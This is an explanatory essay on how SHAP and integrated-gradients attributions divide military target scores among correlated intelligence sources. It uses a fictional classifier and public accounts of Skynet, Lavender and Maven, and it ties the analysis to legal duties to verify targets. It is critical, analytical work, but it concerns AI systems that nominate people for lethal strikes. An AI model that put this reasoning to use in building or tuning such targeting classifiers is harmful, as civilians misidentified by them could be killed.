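# Feature-attribution explanations of fused target scores when the intelligence sources are correlated

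## What would a reviewer need to know about the sources behind a target score?

Feature attribution methods help explain machine-learning models that turn several measurements into one number. They divide that number among the measurements, usually in a bar chart, to show which ones pushed it up and by how much. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which averages a measurement's effect over every order in which the model could receive the measurements, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each measurement along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one.

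Armed forces have reason to want such charts because some now use software to help find targets. The relevant software is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. A targeting classifier learns from records of people whom an intelligence service already regards as fighters, looks for the same traits in everyone else, and gives each person or place a target score, a number that measures how likely that person or place is to be a military target. An analyst, lawyer or commander, here called the reviewer, must then accept or reject each nominated target.

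A classifier's inputs are the variables it reads, such as the number of nights in a month that a phone spends away from its usual area. Inputs come from sources, the streams in which an intelligence service collects its data. Three common sources are intercepts (the calls and messages that a service picks up), movement data (where a phone, vehicle or person has been) and contact networks (who communicates with whom). One source may feed dozens of inputs, and a classifier that draws on several sources fuses them into a single score.

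Two inputs are correlated when a high value of one tends to go with a high value of the other. A correlation coefficient measures the strength of this relation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that either value determines the other exactly. Sources that observe the same people tend to yield strongly correlated inputs, which makes it harder to tell a reviewer which source drove the score.

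### A fictional classifier with three inputs

The classifier described here is fictional, and its numbers exist only so that readers can check the argument by hand. It gives each adult in a district a target score based on three inputs. Input I, from intercepts, measures how closely a person's calls and messages resemble those of known fighters. Input M, from movement data, measures how often the person visits places that fighters use. Input C, from contact networks, measures how many of the person's contacts are already under suspicion.

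The developers standardised all three inputs by subtracting the population average and dividing by the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. An average person therefore has a value of 0, and a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9. The person under review scores 2 on each of I, M and C. If the values follow a bell curve, he is above roughly 98 people in 100 on each input.

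A classifier also needs a rule for combining its inputs. For example, an intercepts-only rule sets the score equal to I, while an averaging rule sets it equal to (I + M + C)/3. Both rules give this person a raw score of 2 and the ordinary person a raw score of 0, so a reviewer who sees only the 2 cannot tell which rule produced it.

### Three meanings of "this source mattered"

When a reviewer is told that the intercepts mattered to a score, the claim may be about the model, the data or the world, and it can be true of one but false of another.

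As a claim about the model, it means the classifier read the intercepts and its output depended on them. Under the intercepts-only rule, the score depends on I but not on M or C, so an engineer could replace the movement and contact values with zeros and the score would stay at 2. Under the averaging rule, each input supplies a third of the score. Answering the question requires only access to the program.

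As a claim about the data, an attribution to the intercepts means that they carried information the other sources lacked. But because the sources have a correlation of 0.9, an analyst who knew only that the person scored 2 on movement and 2 on contacts could predict the intercept value with a standard regression. The prediction is 0.9/1.9 × (2 + 2), or about 1.89, with a typical error of 0.38. The true value, 2, differs from the prediction by about 0.11, well within that error. The same holds for each of the other two sources, so any one source is nearly dispensable once the other two are known, whichever rule the classifier uses.

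As a claim about the world, an attribution to the intercepts means that they independently corroborate the other evidence that the person is a fighter: somebody collected them separately, and they could have disagreed with the rest. The strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on that independence. Suppose that one adult in a thousand in the district is a fighter, that fighters average 2 on each input while everyone else averages 0, and that values in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, a single reading of 2 multiplies the odds that the person is a fighter by about 7.4, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.7%. If the three inputs were independent within each group, three readings of 2 would multiply the odds by about 403 and raise the probability to 29%. With a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the three readings together multiply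 the odds by only 8.5, and the probability rises to 0.85%, barely more than after a single reading.

Where fighters are rare, a correlation between the inputs is not itself a sign of guilt, because fighters scoring high on all of them can explain very little of it. If one person in a thousand is a fighter, fighters would have to score about 95 standard deviations above everyone else to produce a correlation of 0.9 on their own. With a gap of 2 standard deviations, they account for about 0.004 of the 0.9. Nearly all of the correlation must come from the other 999 people, through ordinary life and the way the service collects its data.

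An informant's report that nobody entered into the system had no effect on the model's score, yet it may be the only independent evidence in the file. A reviewer who is told "intercepts: 70%" could take that figure to mean how much the program relied on the intercepts, how far they duplicate other sources, or how strongly they prove the conclusion, and the difference between these matters a great deal.

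### How one handset can fill three streams

Public documents on Skynet show how such correlation arises. In May 2015 The Intercept (2015) published slides that the former contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They describe Skynet as a programme that searched bulk phone records from Pakistan for people who moved like Al Qaeda couriers. According to the slides on cloud analytics in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), analysts used those records to ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also asked who else appeared in the area at that time, who left shortly afterwards, and whether the traveller was one or two steps from a known suspect in the chain of calls.

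Those questions concern movement, communications and contacts, but they can all be answered from a single collection stream, the call records that the agency acquired from Pakistani telecom companies. The traits that Skynet computed from these records include repeated visits to places of interest, overnight trips, co-travellers, common contacts, phones that only receive calls, and frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets. An NSA analyst could sort these traits under the three headings, and they would look like three kinds of intelligence.

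Each time a phone connects to the network, the operator may log the number at the other end, the time and the cell tower. That one event adds an entry to the communications record, a point to the location track and a link to the contact graph. Heavy users therefore leave more of all three, and a switched-off phone leaves none. Human Rights Watch (2024), in its analysis of Israeli military software in Gaza, warned that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, since people in a conflict zone may change numbers or devices suddenly. If the man in the fictional example has given his phone to a cousin, the intercepts, track and contacts will all be the cousin's, and they will still agree with one another.

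Separate sensors reduce this problem but don't remove it, because different collectors can still observe the same underlying fact. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the Gaza war, pointed out that one location may recur in satellite images, phone data and reports from human informants, and that it would probably be a militant's family home. Although these three reports come from different collectors, together they support the conclusion that the man lives there, and they may contain no evidence about whether the building serves any military purpose.

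### Skynet, Lavender and Maven on the public record

No government has published a full description of a classifier that fuses intercepts, movement and contacts into a target score. The closest available account is the set of Skynet courier-detection slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The slides, dated June 2012, record a test on about 55 million selectors (phone numbers and similar identifiers), each described by 80 features. The analysts had only seven known courier pairs, each a phone number and a SIM identity. They held out one pair at a time, trained a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) to distinguish the other six from a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the held-out pair.

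At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%. Over 55 million selectors, those rates would amount to about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. Both rates depend on a very small set of known couriers and on the assumption that phones drawn at random belonged to non-targets.

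The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan denied to The Intercept that he belonged to Al Qaeda. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and had spent his career reporting on militant groups, which requires travelling to where they are and calling people who know them. He already had a number in a US terrorist watch-list database, so Skynet did not create the suspicion against him, and the slides offered no evidence for that suspicion. His case shows why the three meanings need separating. However a chart divided his score between travel and phone behaviour, it could not have shown that his job accounted for both.

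The Skynet material also gives a rare view of what an analyst saw on screen. The sample reports are tables with a row for each phone, listing the cities it had passed through, its contacts among numbers already under surveillance, and labels such as "low use". A workflow slide assigns a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise these reports. Neither set of slides includes an attribution chart or mentions strikes, although The Intercept noted that the United States has chosen drone targets based partly on phone metadata.

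The accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system, contradict each other on basic points. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in the magazine +972 and reprinted as Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system used by the army that learns the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, searches for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army approved its general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to examine why the system had marked a person or look at the raw intelligence.

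The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this. In a statement first issued in June 2024 and updated since, the IDF (2024) called Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence sources. It said that a person's presence in the database is not sufficient to identify him as a target. The IDF also denied, in a reply to the Guardian, using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

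That denial is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said elsewhere. Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that rates people by their likely association with a militant group. The organisation believes the tool is Lavender or something built on the same technology. It also concluded that nobody without access to the system can know fully which data raise a person's rating. Press accounts usually quote features such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, both of which are traits of phone use. These features come from a 2021 book by the unit's commander about an unnamed "target machine". They indicate what he thought such a machine should use, and are not a list of Lavender's inputs.

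Both sides agree that Lavender brings together several intelligence sources, which creates the difficulty. If the officers are right, reviewers received a fused rating with no breakdown, whereas if the IDF is right, analysts received cross-referenced records and had to judge for themselves whether the records were separate.

The American system, Maven Smart System, is larger and better documented. It displays intelligence on a shared map and links it to the planning of strikes, and the company Palantir is its main builder. The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports that the deployment at US Central Command drew on 179 distinct data sources in 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites industry sources who put the present number considerably higher. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI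 to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Manson's figure as more than 179 feeds. The number of feeds doesn't measure the amount of independent evidence, because two feeds may carry the output of the same drone or two analyses of the same phone.

Maven also doesn't fully match the fictional classifier. CSIS describes computer-vision models that find objects in satellite and drone video and mark them with a yellow box. The user picks a detection, compares the weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. The algorithm in that account ranks weapons, and the account describes no single score for a person built from intercepts, movements and contacts. Some of the other feeds may include such scores. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an army targeter who accepted nominations with little insight into why the machine had flagged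 them.

No public evidence shows that any fielded targeting system displays a SHAP chart, an integrated-gradients chart or any similar division of a score among its sources. The published accounts of Skynet, Lavender and Maven describe tables, ratings, map overlays and labelled boxes. Because so much about these systems is secret, the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such display exists. Without public examples, claims about how attribution charts would serve a targeting reviewer have to rest on the mathematics of the methods and on tests in other fields.

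### The demand for an explanation in law and policy

The legal case for explaining a target score begins with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take constant care to spare civilians. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the IDF says its procedures require feasible precautions and its analysts identify targets in line with international law.

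Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that Article 57 implies a need for explanations, though it does not mention them. He reasons that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing the information behind the determination and "how it was weighed". He says the same of distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians, because a commander cannot honestly judge facts he is unaware of. Sullivan grants that an AI system may identify targets more accurately than people do, but objects that the law assigns the judgment to a person, who must be in a position to make it.

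Sullivan's phrase about weighing concerns what the model read, but a reviewer who checks the model's conclusion by other means needs to know which sources are independent. An account of the model's weights does not supply that. An analyst who tests an intercept-driven nomination against a location track from the same handset has repeated the first observation and may believe that he has confirmed it. An opponent could argue that the weights are irrelevant, because commanders have always relied on intelligence staff whose reasoning they did not retrace, and verification means checking the conclusion by other means. That kind of verification still depends on knowing which sources are independent. The IDF's description of its procedure leans toward the opponent's view. An analyst who receives a suggestion from Habsora, a companion system that proposes buildings and other physical objects, must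 independently examine its basis "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on", together with any additional information.

Human Rights Watch, like Sullivan, wants users to be able to check a tool's work and see which data produced its output, and it bases this demand on accountability. Governments have asked for less. NATO's first artificial intelligence strategy named "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The revised strategy, as Sullivan reads it, recommits to the principles but sets no goals for achieving this one. The legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023, calls for "methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent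 and auditable" but does not mention explanation. A developer could satisfy that clause with complete records of how the system was developed, even if the reviewer of a particular nomination saw only a number.

Sullivan suspects that the retreat was caused by the rise of generative models that nobody can explain and by developers' belief that more accurate models must be more opaque. American decisions in 2026 have favoured fast adoption. In March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The reasons CSIS quotes from his memo concern decision advantage and the integration of AI across the force. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to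 keep control over AI-enabled decisions.

Critics of these systems who ask for something specific often ask for audit, as the 2023 Declaration does. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that systems which fuse intelligence and nominate targets must stay auditable, because militaries learn from their errors by reconstructing what analysts saw and assumed, as a US review did after a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021. Such an audit helps investigators after an attack, but Article 57 places its duty on the people who decide beforehand. The commentary cites a tempo of a thousand strikes in 24 hours from the war with Iran, which would give those people about 86 seconds for each decision.

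## How do SHAP and integrated gradients divide a score among inputs?

An attribution chart for the man in the fictional example would show one number each for intercepts, movement and contacts. To get these numbers, SHAP and integrated gradients both compare his score with that of a baseline, which is a reference case or population, and divide the difference among the inputs. The obvious baseline here is the average adult, with 0 on every input, which leaves 2 points to divide under the averaging rule.

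### Revealing the inputs in every order

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount her arrival adds to the profit, averaged over every possible order in which the staff could arrive.

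For a classifier, the inputs take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit. The calculation starts with every input hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how the expected score changes at each step. With n inputs, the attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the intercept input in the fictional classifier, this fraction is 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/6 when only movement is known, 1/6 when only contacts are known, and 1/3 when both are known.

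Most classifiers cannot score a record with gaps in it, so somebody has to decide what v(S) means. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, defined it as the average score of people who share the known values:

v(S) = E( f(X) | X_S = x_S )

Here f is the classifier, X is a person drawn from the population, and x_S are the man's known values. This version, conditional SHAP, is hard to compute because it requires the likely values of the hidden inputs for every combination of known ones. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed a shortcut, now called interventional SHAP, which keeps the known values, fills in the hidden ones with values drawn from the whole population, and averages the resulting scores. A still simpler version, single-baseline SHAP, fills in the hidden values from one reference case.

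Conditional and interventional SHAP agree if the inputs are independent, and they can diverge when a hidden input is correlated with a known one. Suppose for now that the three inputs are independent. Under the averaging rule, revealing the man's intercept value raises the expected score by 2/3, whether or not the other two values are known. The same holds for movement and contacts, so each input receives 0.67. In general, when a score is a weighted sum, SHAP gives each input its weight times the difference between its value and its population average. The intercepts-only rule puts a weight of 1 on intercepts and 0 on the others, so the attributions are 2, 0 and 0.

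### Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and LIME

Three inputs form only eight possible groups, so a person can work out every v(S) by hand. The 80 features in the Skynet test form about 1.2 × 10²⁴ groups, too many for any computer to evaluate. Practical software therefore uses estimators that either sample the groups or exploit the classifier's structure.

Kernel SHAP hides a random selection of inputs, computes the expected score, and repeats this many times. It then fits a regression that predicts the score from which inputs were visible, and the coefficient on each input is its attribution. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly if the regression covers every group of visible inputs and gives the most weight to groups that are nearly empty or nearly full. If it covers only a sample of groups, the attributions are estimates and can differ slightly between runs.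 Chen and colleagues tested such estimators on models with 10, 79 and 280 inputs. A variant of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled group with its complement converged fastest on the two smaller models. On the largest, methods that took extra samples for the inputs with the most variable effects did better.

Tree SHAP works only on decision trees and collections of them, such as Skynet's random forest. Its interventional variant computes interventional SHAP exactly for whatever set of reference people the engineer supplies, while its path-dependent variant approximates conditional SHAP. When a tree splits on a hidden input, the path-dependent variant follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. A reviewer cannot tell which version produced a chart labelled only "SHAP". *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes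 the conditional version as the standard one, while Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that Kernel SHAP uses the interventional version by default.

An older method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), also rests on a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier's output for a single case. LIME generates many similar cases, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest cases the most weight. Near the original case, the score is sensitive to the inputs with large coefficients. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its weighting by rule of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to the score. Kernel SHAP is essentially the same regression with the weighting that makes them add up. *Why Should You Trust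 My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting process adds its own uncertainty, which a bar chart of coefficients does not show.

### Following a straight path from the baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method designed for neural networks. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient at the man's own input values can be misleading. Suppose a classifier's score equals the intercept value I up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The man's intercept value is 2, so the gradient is 0, even though the intercepts raised his score from 0 to 1.

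Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the case:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here x is the case, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. As α grows, all the inputs move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. Halfway along, the man has a value of 1 on each input. The formula averages the gradient for input i over this path and multiplies the average by the input's change from its baseline. For the score that levels off at 1, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The input changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the score.

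Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check this each time. The method requires a score with usable gradients. A random forest's score is flat between jumps, so integrated gradients cannot explain tree ensembles, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) notes. The method therefore cannot be used on the kind of classifier in the Skynet slides.

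In a weighted sum, the gradient for each input is always that input's weight. Integrated gradients therefore gives each input its weight times its difference from the baseline, as SHAP does. With the average adult as the baseline, both methods give the three inputs 0.67 each under the averaging rule, and 2, 0 and 0 under the intercepts-only rule.

### Choosing the baseline

Even in this simple case, the attributions depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as an all-black image for a network that recognises objects. It is less clear what would carry no signal about a person. An adult who owns no phone might have a value of −1 on every input. With that adult as the baseline, the averaging rule puts the man's score 3 points above the baseline score, so each input receives 1 instead of 0.67.

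The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on an arbitrary coding choice. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and sex. With a baseline of 0, the attribution to a man's sex is 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the model and the man are the same. They recommend using a distribution of baselines rather than a single one, as interventional SHAP does when it draws from a population.

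The attributions depend on the population used for comparison. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) examines a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal to the prediction. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

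The same effect would appear in targeting. Suppose the man in the fictional example drives a lorry, and the district's lorry drivers average 1.5 on movement and 0 on the other two inputs. Compared with other lorry drivers, his attributions under the averaging rule are 0.67 for intercepts, 0.17 for movement and 0.67 for contacts. Movement explains a third of his score when he is compared with all adults, but very little of it when he is compared with other lorry drivers. Both sets of attributions are arithmetically correct, but a reviewer needs to know which population the engineer chose to interpret either one.

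### Completeness and the other properties

Supporters justify both methods by properties that any fair division should have. The best known is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score. SHAP satisfies it because the score changes in each order of adding inputs sum to that difference, and averaging over the orders preserves the total. Integrated gradients satisfies it because integrating a function's slope along a path gives the function's total change.

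Completeness guarantees that the chart accounts for the whole gap, but it says little about whether the division is right. Under the averaging rule, attributions of 2, 0 and 0 would be complete too, and so would 5, −4 and 1. Other properties have to narrow the choice:

- The dummy property gives zero to any input that the classifier does not use.
- Symmetry gives equal amounts to two inputs that play the same role in the classifier and have the same values in the case and the baseline.
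- Linearity means that if a classifier averages two models, its attributions are the averages of theirs.

Shapley proved that, once v is fixed, only his formula has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which writes v as a sum of simple games. Each game has a fixed value when every input in some group is present, and zero otherwise. Symmetry and completeness require that value to be split equally within the group, the dummy property gives zero to inputs outside it, and linearity allows the results to be added across games.

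This proof matters less for classifiers than it appears to, because it takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi counted several definitions of v in the literature, each with its own unique Shapley values, and argued that uniqueness therefore does not determine which method to use. They also found a mistake in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem, which dropped symmetry as redundant. For example, if the score is I × M × C, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, a method that always reveals the inputs in the order I, M, C gives all the credit to C. This asymmetric method still has the three properties that Lundberg and Lee said were enough to single out the Shapley value.

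Sundararajan and colleagues added implementation invariance, which requires two neural networks with identical outputs for every input to receive identical attributions. Integrated gradients has this property because a gradient depends only on the outputs. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP that works backwards through a network's layers, does not. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for the score I × M × C, Deep SHAP gives C half the credit if the network multiplies I by M first and a quarter if it multiplies M by C first, even though the score is the same either way.

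Later researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claims that integrated gradients is unique. In response, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of properties, each of which singles out the method within a defined class. A reviewer gains little from any of these theorems without a reason to prefer one list of properties to another.

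### When the two methods disagree

SHAP and integrated gradients can divide the same score differently even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a classifier's score is I² × M, where I is the intercept value and M is the movement value. The man's inputs are both 2, giving a score of 8, and the baseline inputs are both 0, giving a score of 0.

With two inputs, single-baseline SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders. If intercepts come first, the score stays at 2² × 0 = 0, and movement then raises it to 8. If movement comes first, the score stays at 0 until intercepts raise it to 8. Each input adds 8 in one order and 0 in the other, so each receives 4.

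Integrated gradients moves both inputs together, so both equal 2α at a point α along the path. The gradient for I is 2 × I × M, or 8α², which averages 8/3 over the path. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives I 5.33. The gradient for M is I², or 4α², which averages 4/3 and gives M 2.67. Both divisions add up to 8.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that when a score is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, SHAP splits it equally among the inputs involved, and integrated gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents. They consider the equal split crude, giving the example of a score in which one input is raised to the power of 100 and another is not. The equal split can be defended, though, because the man's whole score would vanish if either the intercept or the movement value fell to zero, so neither input could have produced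 any of it alone. The proportional split reflects how steeply the score responds to each input as the inputs rise from the baseline. Which split a reviewer needs depends on the question being asked.

The disagreement gets worse when SHAP averages over a whole population. Let I and M be independent across the district, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of I² is then 1. If movement is revealed first, the expected score rises from 0 to 1 × 2 = 2, and the intercept value adds the remaining 6. If intercepts are revealed first, the expected score stays at 2² × 0 = 0, and movement adds 8. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 3 to intercepts and 5 to movement. Averaging integrated gradients over a population, a variant that Sarpong and Commey call Expected Gradients, gives a different result again.

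| Method | Baseline | Intercepts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | average adult (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | average adult (0, 0) | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| SHAP | whole population | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | whole population | 4.67 | 3.33 |

All four calculations use the same classifier, man and score, but two identify intercepts as the source that drove the score, one identifies movement, and one gives both equal weight. LIME does not resolve the disagreement. If the neighbouring cases are very close to the man's, its coefficients approach the gradients at his position, 8 for intercepts and 4 for movement. Multiplied by the distance of 2, they total 24, three times the score.

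The methods also differ when the score is the lower of the intercept and movement values, a rule a cautious developer might choose so that a person scores highly only if both are high. For a person with 1 on intercepts and 3 on movement, integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to intercepts, the input that limits it, while SHAP assigns 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. For the man with 2 on both inputs, integrated gradients is undefined, because the two values stay equal along the whole path and the gradient does not exist where they are equal.

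### What an attribution measures

An attribution is an amount of score. If intercepts receive 0.67 of the man's 2 points, the chart may display that as 33%, but it does not mean the intercepts have a 33% chance of being right. Attributions can be negative, and an input's share of the score can exceed 100%. Under the averaging rule, a person with 4 on intercepts and −1 each on movement and contacts scores 0.67. The attributions are 1.33, −0.33 and −0.33, so the intercepts account for 200% of the score.

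The confusion is harder to avoid when the score is a probability. Suppose the classifier computes the probability from the earlier Bayes example, in which the three inputs are independent within each group and readings of 2 on all three give a 29% chance that the man is a fighter. Readings of 0 on all three give a probability close to zero. The inputs play identical roles, so both methods give each of them about 9.6 percentage points. In the SHAP calculation, however, the first value revealed adds about 0.01 points, the second 0.7, and the third 28. The average of 9.6 does not show how much the result depends on all three readings being high together.

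Engineers can instead explain the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the man is a fighter. Each reading then adds 4, in any order, because evidence from independent sources is additive on that scale. The bars would again be equal, but their lengths would mean something different, so a reviewer needs to know the scale as well as the baseline.

On either scale, the attributions depend only on the classifier, the baseline and the values fed into it. They do not measure how far the score would fall if a source were withdrawn, or how accurate the source is. If a translator misheard a call and the mistake raised the man's intercept value to 2, the intercepts would receive the same attribution as if a correct translation had produced that value.

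## Why does the division change when the sources are correlated?

The two versions of SHAP differ only in how they fill in a hidden input. Interventional SHAP draws values from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws them from people who share the known values. In the fictional district, where every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9, this difference determines how many sources appear on the chart.

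### Two charts for one intercepts-only score

Take the intercepts-only rule, which sets the score equal to I, and the man who scores 2 on all three inputs. Suppose the calculation has revealed only his movement value. Interventional SHAP fills in the intercept value from the whole district, where the average is 0, and gets an expected score of 0. Conditional SHAP uses only adults whose movement value is also 2. If the inputs follow a bell curve, these people average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on intercepts, so the expected score is already 1.8. Revealing the contact value as well raises the estimate to 1.89, the regression prediction from earlier. The eight possible groups of revealed inputs give these expected scores:

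| Inputs revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| I | 2 | 2 |
| M | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 1.8 |
| I and M | 2 | 2 |
| I and C | 2 | 2 |
| M and C | 0 | 1.89 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

SHAP then averages what each input adds, using the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Under the interventional rule, revealing the intercepts always adds 2 and revealing anything else adds nothing, so the attributions are 2, 0 and 0. Under the conditional rule the sums are:

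Intercepts: 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.11 = 0.77

Movement: 1/3 × 1.8 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.62

Contacts get 0.62 by the same sum as movement. The three attributions add up to 2, apart from rounding, so completeness holds, but 62% of the credit goes to movement and contacts, which the classifier never reads. Nearly all of that credit comes from the orders in which one of these two is revealed first. When movement is first, for example, its value is a good guide to the still hidden intercept value, and movement gets the credit for that prediction.

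The misplaced share grows with the correlation. It is zero for independent inputs, 39% at a correlation of 0.5, and approaches two thirds as the three inputs become copies of one another. It also depends on how many inputs the engineer puts on the chart. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for a weighted sum of two standardised inputs. An input with zero weight still receives half the correlation, times the other input's weight, times its own value. For a chart with only intercepts and movement, that gives movement 0.45 × 1 × 2 = 0.9 and leaves 1.1 for intercepts. Adding contacts, which the classifier also ignores, cuts the intercepts to 0.77. With nine ignored inputs, all correlated at 0.9 with the intercepts and one another, the intercepts would keep 0.26, or 13% of the score. Since one source may feed dozens of inputs, the size of its combined bar depends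 partly on how many inputs the engineer makes from it.

### What a reviewer could take from each chart

The averaging rule, (I + M + C)/3, uses all three sources, and both versions of SHAP give each input 0.67 for this man. A reviewer with conditional charts would therefore see shares of 33, 33 and 33% for this rule, and 38, 31 and 31% for a classifier that uses only intercepts. Few people would act differently on those two charts, and the second makes a score based on one source look corroborated.

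Interventional charts clearly separate the two classifiers, because the intercepts-only rule gets a single bar. But that chart doesn't show that the other two sources already predicted the intercept value to within 0.11. A reviewer might treat the movement record as an independent check on the nomination because the rule didn't use it, when the record was very unlikely to disagree. The interventional chart for the averaging rule can mislead too, because it has three equal bars although the three readings together are barely stronger evidence than one.

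The two versions agree on the averaging rule only because the man's three values are equal. For a person with 2 on intercepts and 1 on each of the other sources, the score is 1.33. Interventional SHAP divides it into 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, and conditional SHAP into 0.92, 0.21 and 0.21. In the conditional calculation, a high intercept value raises the expected movement and contact values. The actual values are lower than expected, which reduces the shares assigned to those two sources.

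Only one step of the conditional SHAP calculation answers the question about the data, which is what the service learned from the intercepts that it did not learn from the other sources. In that step, the intercepts come last, after movement and contacts, and add 0.11. SHAP gives this step a weight of one third and averages it with steps in which the intercepts come first and add 2. The reviewer sees only the resulting 0.77.

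### Scoring people who do not exist

The interventional rule combines the man's known values with other people's values for the hidden inputs. When the inputs are strongly correlated, most of these combinations are unrealistic. Adults with an intercept value of 2 average 1.8 on movement, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A movement value of 0, the average for all adults, is 4.1 standard deviations below that, and about one in 55,000 adults with an intercept value of 2 has a movement value that low. Half of all adults have a movement value of 0 or less, so half of the random fill-ins produce a record at least that unusual. About five in six fill-ins are more than 2 standard deviations from 1.8.

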